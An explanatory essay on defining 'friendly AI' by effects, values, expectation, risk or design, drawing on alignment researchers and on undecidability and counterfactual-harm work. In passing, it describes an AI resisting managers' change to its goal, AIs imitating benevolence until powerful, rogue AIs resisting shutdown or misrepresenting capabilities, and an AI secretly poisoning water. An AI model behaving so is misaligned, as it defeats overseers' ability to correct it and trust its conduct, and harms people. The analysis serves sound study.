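# Defining friendly AI by its effect on humanity when the system has no human values

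## What does "friendly AI" mean?

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the non-profit Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term. "Friendly" refers to the AI's effect on people, not its manner, so a friendly AI could be curt or dull. It need not even be sentient, according to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of the early debate.

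The term "friendly AI" has two definitions. Under the first, an AI is friendly if it has a positive effect on humanity. Under the second, it is friendly if it reliably acts on human values, meaning what people care about for its own sake, including what they would care about on reflection. The difference usually doesn't matter, because the machine a writer imagines meets both definitions. It matters when a system has no human values, since that system cannot meet the second definition but might meet the first. However, "a positive effect on humanity" leaves much unspecified, and it is not obvious that anyone could design or judge a machine by it.

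### The definition by results

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term "friendly AI" to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term covered any outward behaviour a human would roughly call friendly, however the system produced it. A designer might copy the human instincts for friendship or use something with no counterpart in people. Because he meant to include all such systems, even those far beyond human ability, Yudkowsky excluded any method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

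Yudkowsky applied this standard even to an AI that makes every choice by taking whichever option comes first in alphabetical order. He expected such a machine to be incoherent, with its actions cancelling each other out. But if it did behave in a friendly way, and kept doing so while it rewrote its own code, he would have called it "an excellent and entirely acceptable decision system". He wrote that he was interested in the external results. He still considered the AI's internals for a practical reason. As far as anyone knows, a mind can act coherently only by modelling the world and predicting what its actions will do, so good results depend on how the AI works inside.

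*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a shorter introduction from the same spring, words the definition slightly differently, describing a friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". "On the whole" allows benefits to some people to offset harm to others. A vaccination programme that saves ten thousand people and kills three through side effects is beneficial on the whole, yet it does harm people. Yudkowsky saw some of the difficulty. He granted that there may be extenuating circumstances when an AI kills someone, as there may be for a doctor who ends the life of a terminally ill patient at the patient's request. Neither wording specifies how much benefit is needed to excuse a given amount of harm.

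### The definition by values

By 2010 Yudkowsky was using the term differently. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) applied it to AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the AI improves itself. They argued that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but that it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do. For example, no inspection of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could show that it would win, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. This is a good argument for checking an AI's motives, but not for defining friendliness by them, since the guarantee would be of little use if benevolent motives did not tend to bring good results.

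Reference works define friendly AI both by its effect on humanity and by its values. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, in a version from about 2014, first defines it as a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) that would have a positive effect on humanity. The next sentence credits Yudkowsky with coining the term to discuss superintelligent agents that "reliably implement human values". The LessWrong entry moves just as quickly from an AI that produces beneficial outcomes to AIs that promote humane values. A reader could easily mistake one definition for an explanation of the other.

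*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a 2012 LessWrong post by ChrisHallquist, lists four definitions found in the writing of one fairly small circle: an AI whose actions are beneficial on the whole, an AI with specified motivations, AI systems designed to be low-risk, and an AI with a stable and desirable utility function (a formula that scores outcomes). ChrisHallquist worried that writers who slide between a broad definition and a narrow one never have to argue that the narrow approach is right. Hardly anyone objects to AI that benefits people, but it takes an argument to get from there to a machine with one particular kind of motive. He also noted that an AI could meet one definition and not another. Some people wanted to build an AI on extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and he pointed out that a flawed extrapolation might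 still do people good on the whole. Phil Goetz, in a harsher reply, thought the term's purpose was to get people to agree that friendly AI is a good thing before they know what it means.

### How the definitions come apart

A planning system whose only objective is to maximize wheat yield could end a famine over ten years. Judged by its results, the system would be friendly so far, but it would never have been friendly in its values, because feeding people is not part of its objective.

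Conversely, an AI can have human values and a harmful effect, as an example adapted from Yudkowsky shows. He imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, are in violent political conflict over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer, which can be tested. He argued that a perfectly friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side in fact minimizes accidents. If the controller were instead an AI that valued life just as the planet's people do but had bad accident statistics, it would send everyone to the more dangerous side, and people would die.

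Yudkowsky uses "failure of Friendliness" to mean a mistake that leads an otherwise Friendly AI to act in an unfriendly way, perhaps because it misunderstands something about the world. The word "otherwise" implies that something besides the action at hand can make an AI friendly, so even the results-first definition in his book requires more than a count of individual results.

### Objectives, expected value and superintelligence

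An objective is what the makers of a system build or train it to bring about. Researchers often write it as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that fulfil the objective better. A system seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so it cannot simply pick the outcome with the highest number. The usual recipe is to compute an expected value for each action, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

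EV(action) = p₁ × U(outcome 1) + p₂ × U(outcome 2) + …

The system then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the traffic controller's utility is minus the number of accidents in a day. Driving on the right leads to 10 accidents with probability 0.9 and to 30 with probability 0.1, while driving on the left leads to 15 for certain. The expected values are −12 and −15, so the controller picks the right. One time in ten this results in 30 accidents, twice as many as driving on the left, even though the reasoning was correct. The choice of utility function also matters a great deal, because the controller could get the highest possible score, zero, by never letting a car leave the garage.

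These ideas are more pressing for superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thought such a system might become unstoppably powerful and that its designers would have to specify its original motivations, so he considered it crucial that they choose human-friendly ones.

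That advice assumes that a superintelligence could have other goals. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, a claim Yudkowsky also accepts. The LessWrong entry adds that almost any goal gives a very capable AI reasons to act in ways that endanger people, and concludes that the vast majority of possible superintelligences would be unfriendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that an AI could be dangerous without malice, because human survival takes scarce resources and the AI may have other uses for them.

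András Kornai denies the orthogonality thesis. In a 2014 paper that Wikipedia quotes, he held that the logic of artificial general intelligences would compel them to behave morally. If he is right, the two definitions hardly differ for the most capable machines, because anything that reasoned well enough would also be moral. But his claim that good reasoning produces concern for others in every mind is much stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that a brilliant system with an indifferent goal be possible. The wheat planner could be superb at agronomy and never consider whom the wheat is for. Describing such a machine doesn't prove that it could exist, but it does put the burden of proof on Kornai.

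### Three ways to lack human values

A system may lack human values because it has no goals. The toaster in *What is Friendly AI?* burns bread as readily as it makes toast, and its effect on people depends on who uses it and how. A thermostat is closer to having a goal. Yudkowsky described one that cools a room at 74 degrees and heats it at 72. It steers the room towards 73, although that number may not appear in its program.

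Richard Kennaway's standard, that a system has a goal only if the goal helps select what the system does, is more useful for judging machines than the view some hold that every system has goals. In the discussion under ChrisHallquist's post, Tim Tyler argued that a utility function can express the actions of any computable agent. Kennaway replied that this amounts to giving a 1 to whatever the agent did and a 0 to everything else, and that nobody can use a score to choose an action if the score exists only once the action is known. Tyler protested that his procedure was not circular because he had started from an existing model of the agent.

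Other systems have goals that do not refer to human good. Deep Blue searched for winning positions, and Kasparov's welfare was not a factor in its search. The wheat planner is the same kind of system, but it has more power over people's lives. Its effects are good as long as pursuing its goal happens to benefit people.

Finally, a system may be able to learn what people value without having a motive to learn it or act on it. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of a car-factory AI whose fixed, highest goal is to paint cars green. When the managers decide they want red cars, the AI may understand this and still resist a change to its goal, because it predicts that with a new goal it would paint the cars red, which is a loss by the standard of its present goal.

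Yudkowsky and colleagues described a more dangerous version, in which unsafe AIs imitate benevolence until they become powerful, because people who saw through them early would destroy them. Imitating benevolence well takes a good knowledge of human values. This is the hardest case for anyone who judges an AI by its effects, because an observer would see a long run of good behaviour whether the benevolence was real or imitated.

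### From "friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

The term has largely gone out of use. According to a note above the LessWrong entry, "AI alignment" replaced it around 2015, and the Alignment Forum's copy of the entry still carried that note in September 2026. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" in late October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. People at MIRI recall that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested the new word to them in 2014. Russell has said he did not coin the name.

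"Alignment" replaced "friendly AI" partly because "friendly" misled people into thinking the problem was about putting good values into a machine. MIRI had meant the whole technical problem of getting good outcomes from powerful AI, which could include confining a system or limiting what it can do. "Alignment" sounded more neutral, but the confusion continued because Russell had understood friendliness as giving AI good goals that defer to humans, and he and MIRI each used the new word with their old meaning. Researchers now distinguish intent alignment (the AI is trying to do what its operator wants) from impact alignment (its actions are good for people, or at least not bad).

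### What a definition by impact has to settle

The 2001 wording leaves open four matters that anyone who defines friendliness by impact must settle.

1. What to judge. It could be a single action, everything a system does over some period, or the design before the system has done anything. Yudkowsky's glossary has one entry for an AI that its makers designed to be Friendly and another for an AI that is currently Friendly, and the traffic controller with the bad statistics might fit one entry and not the other.
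2. The baseline, meaning the situation with which to compare the world that contains the AI's action. A controller that allows 12 accidents a day is a benefit if human traffic officers would have allowed 20, and a harm if the rival system would have allowed 5.
3. The measure of a good effect. The Dexters and Sinisters are an easy case because both want fewer accidents. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, two critics whom Wikipedia quotes, argued that the criteria behind friendly AI work only with great powers of prediction and with certainty and consensus about how to value the different outcomes.
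4. The people who count, and how much. Cheap wheat can end a famine in one country and ruin the farmers of another. Somebody has to decide whether people not yet born are in the sum, and how large a gain for some makes up for a loss to others.

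## Is an AI friendly because of its results, its prospects or its design?

In 2009 the LessWrong wiki defined friendly AI as an artificial general intelligence with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". On 1 November a contributor called Anonym objected on the entry's talk page that this implied a good effect was enough. Anonym thought the AI's design must also have made good effects very likely. Another editor, Zack M. Davis, agreed to change the entry, but Vladimir Nesov changed it back, commenting that the impossibility of getting a good effect by luck is "a conclusion down the road, not definition".

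Six months later Anonym proposed a thought experiment. An AI's first act is to flip a fair coin. On heads it destroys humanity, and on tails it solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture. Either way it then destroys itself. If the coin lands tails, the AI's only effect on humanity is the solved conjecture, so it counts as friendly under the wiki's definition. Anonym thought the term was pointless if it could apply to an AI that was just as likely to kill everyone.

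Nesov answered the same day that people judge a system by what they expect from it rather than by looking back at what it did. He said the AI is bad on net before the flip, and good or bad afterward depending on the result. "What will actually happen is not a property of our system," he wrote, so it cannot determine whether the system is friendly. Anonym replied that this conceded the point, because anyone who judges by expectation is no longer judging by effect alone. Nesov called the sentence a simplification and invited a better wording, as long as it made the point no harder to convey.

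Anonym was right about the logic. Nesov kept the wording that defines a friendly AI by its effect, but applied it as if it meant expected effect. After the coin lands tails, the coin-flip AI is friendly under only one of these two definitions. Later editors didn't settle the matter. One version of the entry gave the term a general meaning (any artificial general intelligence with a positive effect) and a specific one (the designs that Yudkowsky argued were the only ones likely to have such an effect). The next version went back to a superintelligence that "produces good, beneficial outcomes".

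### Four definitions

Let V be how well things go for people with an AI minus how well they go in some baseline situation. Choosing the baseline is a separate problem, but we can use V to state four different things that "friendly" might mean.

1. Results: V > 0 in the world that actually comes about.
2. Expectation: E[V] > 0, where E[V] is the expected value of V.
3. Risk: P(V < −h) < ε. Here h is the size of harm that counts as serious, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a harm that large.
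4. Design: the AI has some feature F such that P(V > 0) is at least 1 − ε in every circumstance from a stated range, and this would no longer hold if the makers took F out.

The design definition is one way to state Anonym's original demand. A traffic controller that forecasts accidents and picks the safer side of the road may meet it, because its good effects would stop if someone removed the forecasting. The coin-flip AI does not meet it, because nothing in its design makes tails more likely than heads.

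The definitions also disagree about less fanciful machines. Suppose a medical AI has a 99% chance of saving a thousand lives and a 1% chance of killing fifty thousand people. Counting a thousand lives as 1, its expected effect is

E[V] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = +0.49,

which comes to 490 lives saved. By the expectation definition this AI is friendly, yet few people would call it that. The table gives the verdicts on it and on two other machines, if serious harm means anything worse than −10 and ε is one in a thousand.

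| Machine | Results | Expectation | Risk | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip AI, after tails | friendly | not friendly | not friendly | not friendly |
| Medical AI, if all goes well | friendly | friendly | not friendly | not friendly |
| A machine that does nothing | not friendly | not friendly | friendly | not friendly |

A defender of expected value could say that the medical AI's bad outcome should be scored lower than −50. At −100, for example, the expected effect drops to −0.01. This is a fair reply when the scores are guesses, but here they count lives. Fifty thousand deaths are fifty times a thousand, so −50 is the right score, and the reluctance to call the machine friendly remains.

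Part of the reluctance makes sense when there are many such machines. A hundred independent machines would have an expected total of +49 and about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. People might accept that risk if the survivors could still benefit from the gains, but not if the disaster were human extinction, because there would be no later gains to offset it.

A limit on risk deals with this, but a machine that does nothing would meet it. The limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since the medical AI fails if it is set at one in a thousand and passes if it is set at one in fifty. And all harms beyond h count the same, so a 0.09% chance of extinction is as acceptable as a 0.09% chance of a harm slightly worse than −10. A usable risk definition would have to require expected benefit as well and lower ε as the harm grows.

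The results definition is closest to what people care about, but a designer can't use it because the results appear only after someone has built and run the machine. Any judgment by results is also provisional while the machine's effects continue. The LessWrong entry has a category for one such case, the "Proto-Friendly AI", which is dangerous now but is changing itself in ways that will eventually make it friendly. If such a machine did great harm in its first year and great good in the next fifty, whether it counted as friendly would depend on when someone judged it.

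### Whose probabilities count?

Expected effect and risk both depend on probabilities, and different people can assign different probabilities to the same event. Anyone who reads the coin-flip AI's program will say the odds are even. But suppose the "coin" is a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number called the seed. Someone who knows the seed can work out whether humanity survives. For that person, one outcome has probability 1 and the other 0, so the expected effect is the same as the actual effect. The expectation definition was supposed to replace the results definition, but the two are equivalent for an observer who knows everything.

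Using the designers' probabilities would reward carelessness, since a team that never looked for ways its system could fail might sincerely expect no failures. The AI's own probabilities are no better, since the traffic controller with bad accident statistics expects to save lives by sending everyone to the more dangerous side of the road. Polling the public would not help either if an AI imitates benevolence until it is powerful, because people will trust it more the longer it behaves well.

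A more sensible choice is the probability that a competent examiner would assign on stated evidence at a stated date. The evidence could include the program, its training record and any test results. Engineers certify bridges in roughly this way. However, this choice makes friendliness depend on what the examiner knows. If the examiner later found a flaw that had been there all along, most people would say that it had been wrong to call the AI friendly, not that the AI was friendly until the flaw was found.

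The design definition fits that way of speaking better. Under it, whether a machine is friendly depends on what it would do across a range of circumstances, even if nobody knows what that is. The examiner's evidence can justify believing that the machine is friendly, but it doesn't make the machine friendly. However, somebody must choose the range. A controller that works in every kind of weather might fail the first time a city bans private cars, and it is not obvious whether that should count against its design. Yudkowsky chose a strict range early on, when he required that an AI keep behaving well while it rewrites its own code.

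### Definitions from alignment research

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition concerns only motives. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wants. Better knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned. An aligned AI might even build a dangerous successor by mistake.

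He kept the definition narrow to separate a problem he thought urgent from others that he thought could wait or would need different methods. Rohin Shah, another researcher, supported this division by arguing that an AI that is trying to do what people want can still make mistakes, but seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

An AI can be intent-aligned without caring about people, because it only needs a motive to do what its operator wants. Intent alignment is therefore an attractive way to get good results from a machine without human values, but the results depend on the operator, and a fraudster's perfectly aligned assistant helps with fraud. Wei Dai, who debated the definition at length with Christiano, argued that even an aligned AI might change what people want for the worse, for example by giving them power faster than their moral judgement can develop or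 by offering them entertainment they cannot resist.

Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to be "trying" to do something, and a machine is not necessarily trying to do what its makers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people spend their lives trying to have as many children as possible. He thought the phrase "what the operator wants" was an even bigger problem.

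Under Evan Hubinger's 2020 definition, an agent is impact aligned if it takes no action that people would judge to be harmful or dangerous. This is close to the results definition but doesn't require any benefit, so a machine that does nothing meets it. People's judgement also depends on how much they know. If an AI secretly adds a slow poison to a reservoir, people who see only clean water will judge its actions to be fine. The definition must therefore refer to the judgement of people who know what the AI did and what resulted.

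A reader of Hubinger's definitions raised another difficulty, using the example of a robot whose objective is to beat its owner at chess. While the robot is weak, it can only make good chess moves, which nobody would object to. A more capable robot with the same objective might discover that it can win by drugging its owner's tea. So an agent can be impact aligned merely because it lacks the ability or the opportunity to do anything bad. Hubinger's definition of intent alignment, which he revised after the exchange, depends on what the agent would do if it pursued its objective as well as possible. The weak chess robot already fails that standard, which is useful to know before making it more capable.

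Stuart Russell, in a 2019 book on controlling AI, calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. This is the expectation definition with V measured as how far people get what they want. By "our objectives" he means everything people might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He needs a meaning that broad because of cases like his geoengineering robot, which achieves one human objective extremely well, making the oceans less acidic, but suffocates humanity to do it.

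The definition leaves open whose expectation counts and what to do when people's objectives conflict. The phrase "to the extent that" makes benefit a matter of degree, so the definition sets no threshold for when a machine is beneficial enough to switch on. Russell proposes a method that could let a machine learn people's preferences from their behaviour, but the definition would make sense even if that method failed.

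The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or misrepresenting what it can do. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do for people. Carlsmith thinks people should be willing to give up some of these benefits for safety, and he calls this outcome "costly non-failure".

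Splitting the aim avoids the trouble with the medical AI, because no quantity of expected cures makes up for a failure on safety. But a world could achieve both goals and still leave most people worse off than before. The benefits goal requires only that some people could use superintelligent AI to cure cancer, not that anyone does, and Carlsmith says it is compatible with a totalitarian regime that uses the technology badly. The safety goal doesn't cover AI that does harm on instruction. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and it tries to, the AI has not gone rogue, since its designers intended that. He also doesn't count it as a loss of control when people voluntarily hand power to AIs, though he grants that this could turn out badly.

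Carlsmith left these things out to keep the problem to a manageable size, and he does not claim to have defined a good future. He also does not require what he calls complete alignment, which many earlier writers thought essential. A completely aligned AI would fully share the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The usual argument for requiring this is that a superintelligence would pursue its goals to extremes and resist correction, so even slightly wrong goals would ruin the future. Carlsmith does not take any step of that argument for granted. He expects that limits on an AI's options, together with motives such as a refusal to lie, can do much to make a system safe. If he is right, a system could be safe and very useful while lacking most human values.

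### Can anyone check the effects in advance?

All these definitions are more useful to a designer if someone can tell beforehand whether a system meets them. Developers test AI systems before release, but they can try only some of the situations a system will face. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no single program can determine, for every other program, whether it will harm people.

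The proof builds on a result from the 1930s by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong either way. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop the halting problem, and they call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time.

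Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then runs a routine that harms people.
3. If T stops, the harmful routine runs. If T never stops, the routine never starts, and nobody comes to harm.
4. Apply the harm checker to the new program. If it reports harm, T stops, and if it reports no harm, T runs forever.

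Since nothing can answer that question for every T and I, there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof works for any definition of "harm", provided the machine has some harmful routine that takes a finite time. So even if philosophers agreed on the baseline, the measure of welfare and the people who count, nobody could build a checker that was right about all programs. Some individual programs can still be judged, and anyone can see that one which adds two numbers and then stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence.

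*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the same area of mathematics to draw a stronger conclusion, that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The halting problem alone does not establish this. It rules out a method that works for every program, but some programs are still predictable, such as a calculator written in the same general-purpose language as an unpredictable program.

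The theorem is most damaging to the results definition, because the checker it rules out has to predict what a program will actually do, given the complete state of the world. Someone who judges by expectation or risk has already accepted that the answer may be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate methods, which at best would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But an error rate is an average over some collection of programs. A checker that is wrong about one ordinary program in a million could be wrong every time about programs written to fool it, such as an AI that imitates benevolence.

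Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result to any question about what a program computes if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. They concluded that nobody could always tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Matthew Fox disputes this part of the argument. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), he developed a separate formalism for the traits of machines and found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. It may therefore be possible to decide whether machines are contained or moral. His result weakens the claim that every interesting trait is undecidable, but the proof about harm relies directly on the halting problem and would have to be rebutted separately.

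In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check whether an arbitrary AI has a desired property. They propose that instead of building arbitrary AIs, developers start with a few components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

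Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a judge, a function that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, one could in principle run all 2^L possible inputs and check each output with the judge. But for an input of just 100 bits, a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years. They therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a stock output that it accepts. The system then releases only outputs the judge accepts, but it is slower and sometimes gives a useless answer.

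The proof is sound, but it assumes a judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that could recognise good outputs would already contain a definition of a positive effect on people. It would also need to predict consequences. If the wheat planner orders farmers to plough a certain valley, the judge receives the order, but whether people gain from it depends on the rain and the price of grain. The method guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but a proof about the program cannot by itself show whether those outputs benefit people.

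The guarantee also breaks down when a system runs in a loop. A language model that produces one answer of limited length always stops. An agent that calls the model again and again until a task is finished may never stop, and the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. Melo and colleagues compare this to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the house floods. One of their remedies is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another is an objective that penalises time,

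U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is the better safeguard. A time penalty stops only a system that really pursues U, and whether a system really pursues the objective its makers gave it is one of the things the proof was supposed to establish.

Melo and colleagues make clear that a system can be checkable without being good. The same techniques would let someone build a provably misaligned machine. They help a developer because a computer could in principle determine whether the resulting system is aligned.

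Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted classes of programs and rejected them. Engineers do verify limited kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains, but a superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' check covers one fixed system, while an advanced AI might modify itself the next day. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification, so lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. He also thinks having a second AI supervise the first wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI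 would itself be a general AI that needed checking.

A developer could answer that the AI may modify itself only through the approved operations, so every later version stays in the checkable class. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system is no longer fully general, and he regards such containment measures as real sacrifices. The disagreement is then about how much generality people need. A traffic controller that chooses signal timings from a fixed list and cannot rewrite its own program loses very little by staying in a checkable class, but a machine meant to invent new medicines might lose most of its value.

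## Compared with what does an AI help or harm?

An AI's effect is the difference between what happens and what would have happened in a baseline case, so even a perfect forecast of everything the AI will bring about would not show whether it helps people. Nobody can observe the baseline case, so someone has to choose it and then work out how it would have gone.

The traffic controller that allows 12 accidents a day does better than human officers would have done but worse than the best rival system. Twelve is also more than the 10 accidents a day last year, when the roads were quieter and the city had not yet installed the controller. But it is fewer than the 40 there would be today if the controller did nothing, because the city has since dismissed its officers.

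| Baseline | Accidents a day | Effect of the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The world before the AI acted | 10 | 2 more |
| The world without this AI | 20 | 8 fewer |
| The AI does nothing today | 40 | 28 fewer |
| The best available alternative | 5 | 7 more |

Last year's figure is the easiest baseline to find, but using it attributes every change since then to the controller, including the extra cars. The world without the AI is a more natural baseline for a city deciding whether to buy the controller, but it requires guessing what people would have done instead, which gets harder as the system gets more powerful. Over a century, an AI that changes how people live also changes who is born, so the worlds with and without it contain different people.

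Judging an AI against what would happen if it did nothing rewards it for making people depend on it. Once the officers have gone, almost any controller does better than none, even one that arranged their dismissal. Similarly, if each act is judged separately, an AI that starts a fire and then puts it out gets credit for putting it out. Designers who penalise an AI's side effects run into the same problem.

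Inaction is also not always safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that estimates how much releasing an AI's prediction, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a specified harm. The guardrail blocks the prediction if the increase reaches a threshold. This design treats withholding as the conservative option, which would be wrong for a flood-forecasting system, because people may drown without a warning.

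The best available alternative is the most demanding baseline. Almost every system harms people by this standard, since something better was nearly always possible. The result also depends on which alternatives count as available. The rival controller might not count if it costs ten times as much or if nobody in the city has heard of it.

### The counterfactual account and its two problems

Many philosophers define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) defends a version in which an event is overall harmful for someone if it makes things go worse for that person, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. Erik Carlson says this counterfactual comparative account is probably the most widely held account of harm, but he argues that it is incompatible with the importance harm has for morality and self-interest.

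In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Ben Bradley rejected the account. He thought its problems were so serious, and its rivals so weak, that philosophers should replace the notion of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble", with less problematic ones. He considered two of the account's problems especially serious.

One problem is preemption, in which something else would have done the same damage. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack did not make his life go worse, and the account implies that it did not harm him. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a similar example with a military drone. The drone tries to protect a refugee camp from rebels who are about to kill everyone in it, but it mistakes the refugees'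 camp for the rebels' and bombs it. The refugees would have died either way, yet most people would say that the drone harmed them.

Any definition of friendliness that compares the world with the AI to the world without it has trouble with preemption, where the AI does something that would otherwise have happened through another cause. A developer could excuse almost any damage by showing that a competitor's system would have done it. Benefits shrink in the same way. If an AI discovers a vaccine a week before a human team would have, it gets credit for only a week of use. That may be the right measure for deciding whether to fund the AI, but it is a poor description of what the AI did. An AI that kills people who were about to die anyway is not friendly, even though the comparison counts little harm.

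Hanna responds to preemption by distinguishing overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. The heart attack might have harmed Batman in some respect even if it left him no worse off overall.

Bradley's other problem for the account concerns failing to benefit someone. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

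Hanna replies that the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. But the Joker does this only by getting Batman to change his mind, so if the Joker's actions harm Robin, Batman's change of mind does too, though only a little. The premise that preventing a benefit can be harmful is more obvious when more is at stake. If a thief steals medicine on its way to a patient who dies without it, the theft harms the patient.

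The reply does not imply that every missed chance to help is a harm. Batman might consider giving Robin the Batmobile and decide against it. If he had not made that decision, he might never have thought of the idea, in which case Robin would be no better off. Hanna also separates the size of a harm from its moral importance. He suspects that people hesitate to say Batman harmed Robin because they tend to call an act harmful only if they think it wrong.

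His view gives sensible results for some machines. If an AI designs a malaria vaccine and then deletes the design, it harms the people who would have received the vaccine. An AI that never worked on malaria probably doesn't harm them. But these results depend on which alternative history is closest to the real one, which can be unclear when the agent is a machine. The closest history in which the AI didn't delete the design might differ from the real one by one instruction or by an entire training run.

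*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a more recent paper, argues that preemption and related objections arise because the account applies the same criterion to every act. It proposes prioritizing the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. That seems right, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are relevant.

### A formula for harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned the counterfactual account into a formula that an algorithm can use. The following example, a starker version of one of theirs, shows why they did this.

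Of 100 patients with a disease, 50 would survive untreated. Treatment A saves 30 of the other 50 and kills nobody. Treatment B saves all 50 who would have died but kills 20 who would have lived. Both treatments leave 80 people alive, so an AI that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either. Yet compared with no treatment, B harms 20 people and A harms none.

For a finite number of possible outcomes, the formula is

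h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action, ā the default action, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome, and U the utility of the person affected. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had.

If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the harm to a patient who died after receiving B is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because this patient would certainly have lived untreated. A patient who died after receiving A would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. Averaged over all 100 patients, the expected harm is 0.2 for B and 0 for A. In the original example, the drug's lethal side effect occurs regardless of whether a patient would have survived the disease. Half of the 20 people it kills would have died anyway, so the expected harm is 0.1.

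The "max" stops gains from cancelling losses. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases in which the person does better than under the default. Richens and colleagues proved that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. This difference is 0.3 for both A (0.3 − 0) and B (0.5 − 0.2). An AI that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

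To change this, they subtract a penalty from the utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how strongly the AI avoids harm. Suppose chemists improved B so that it killed only 5 of the patients who would have lived. B would then leave 95 people alive, but an AI with λ above 3 would still choose A, because 95 − 5λ would be less than 80.

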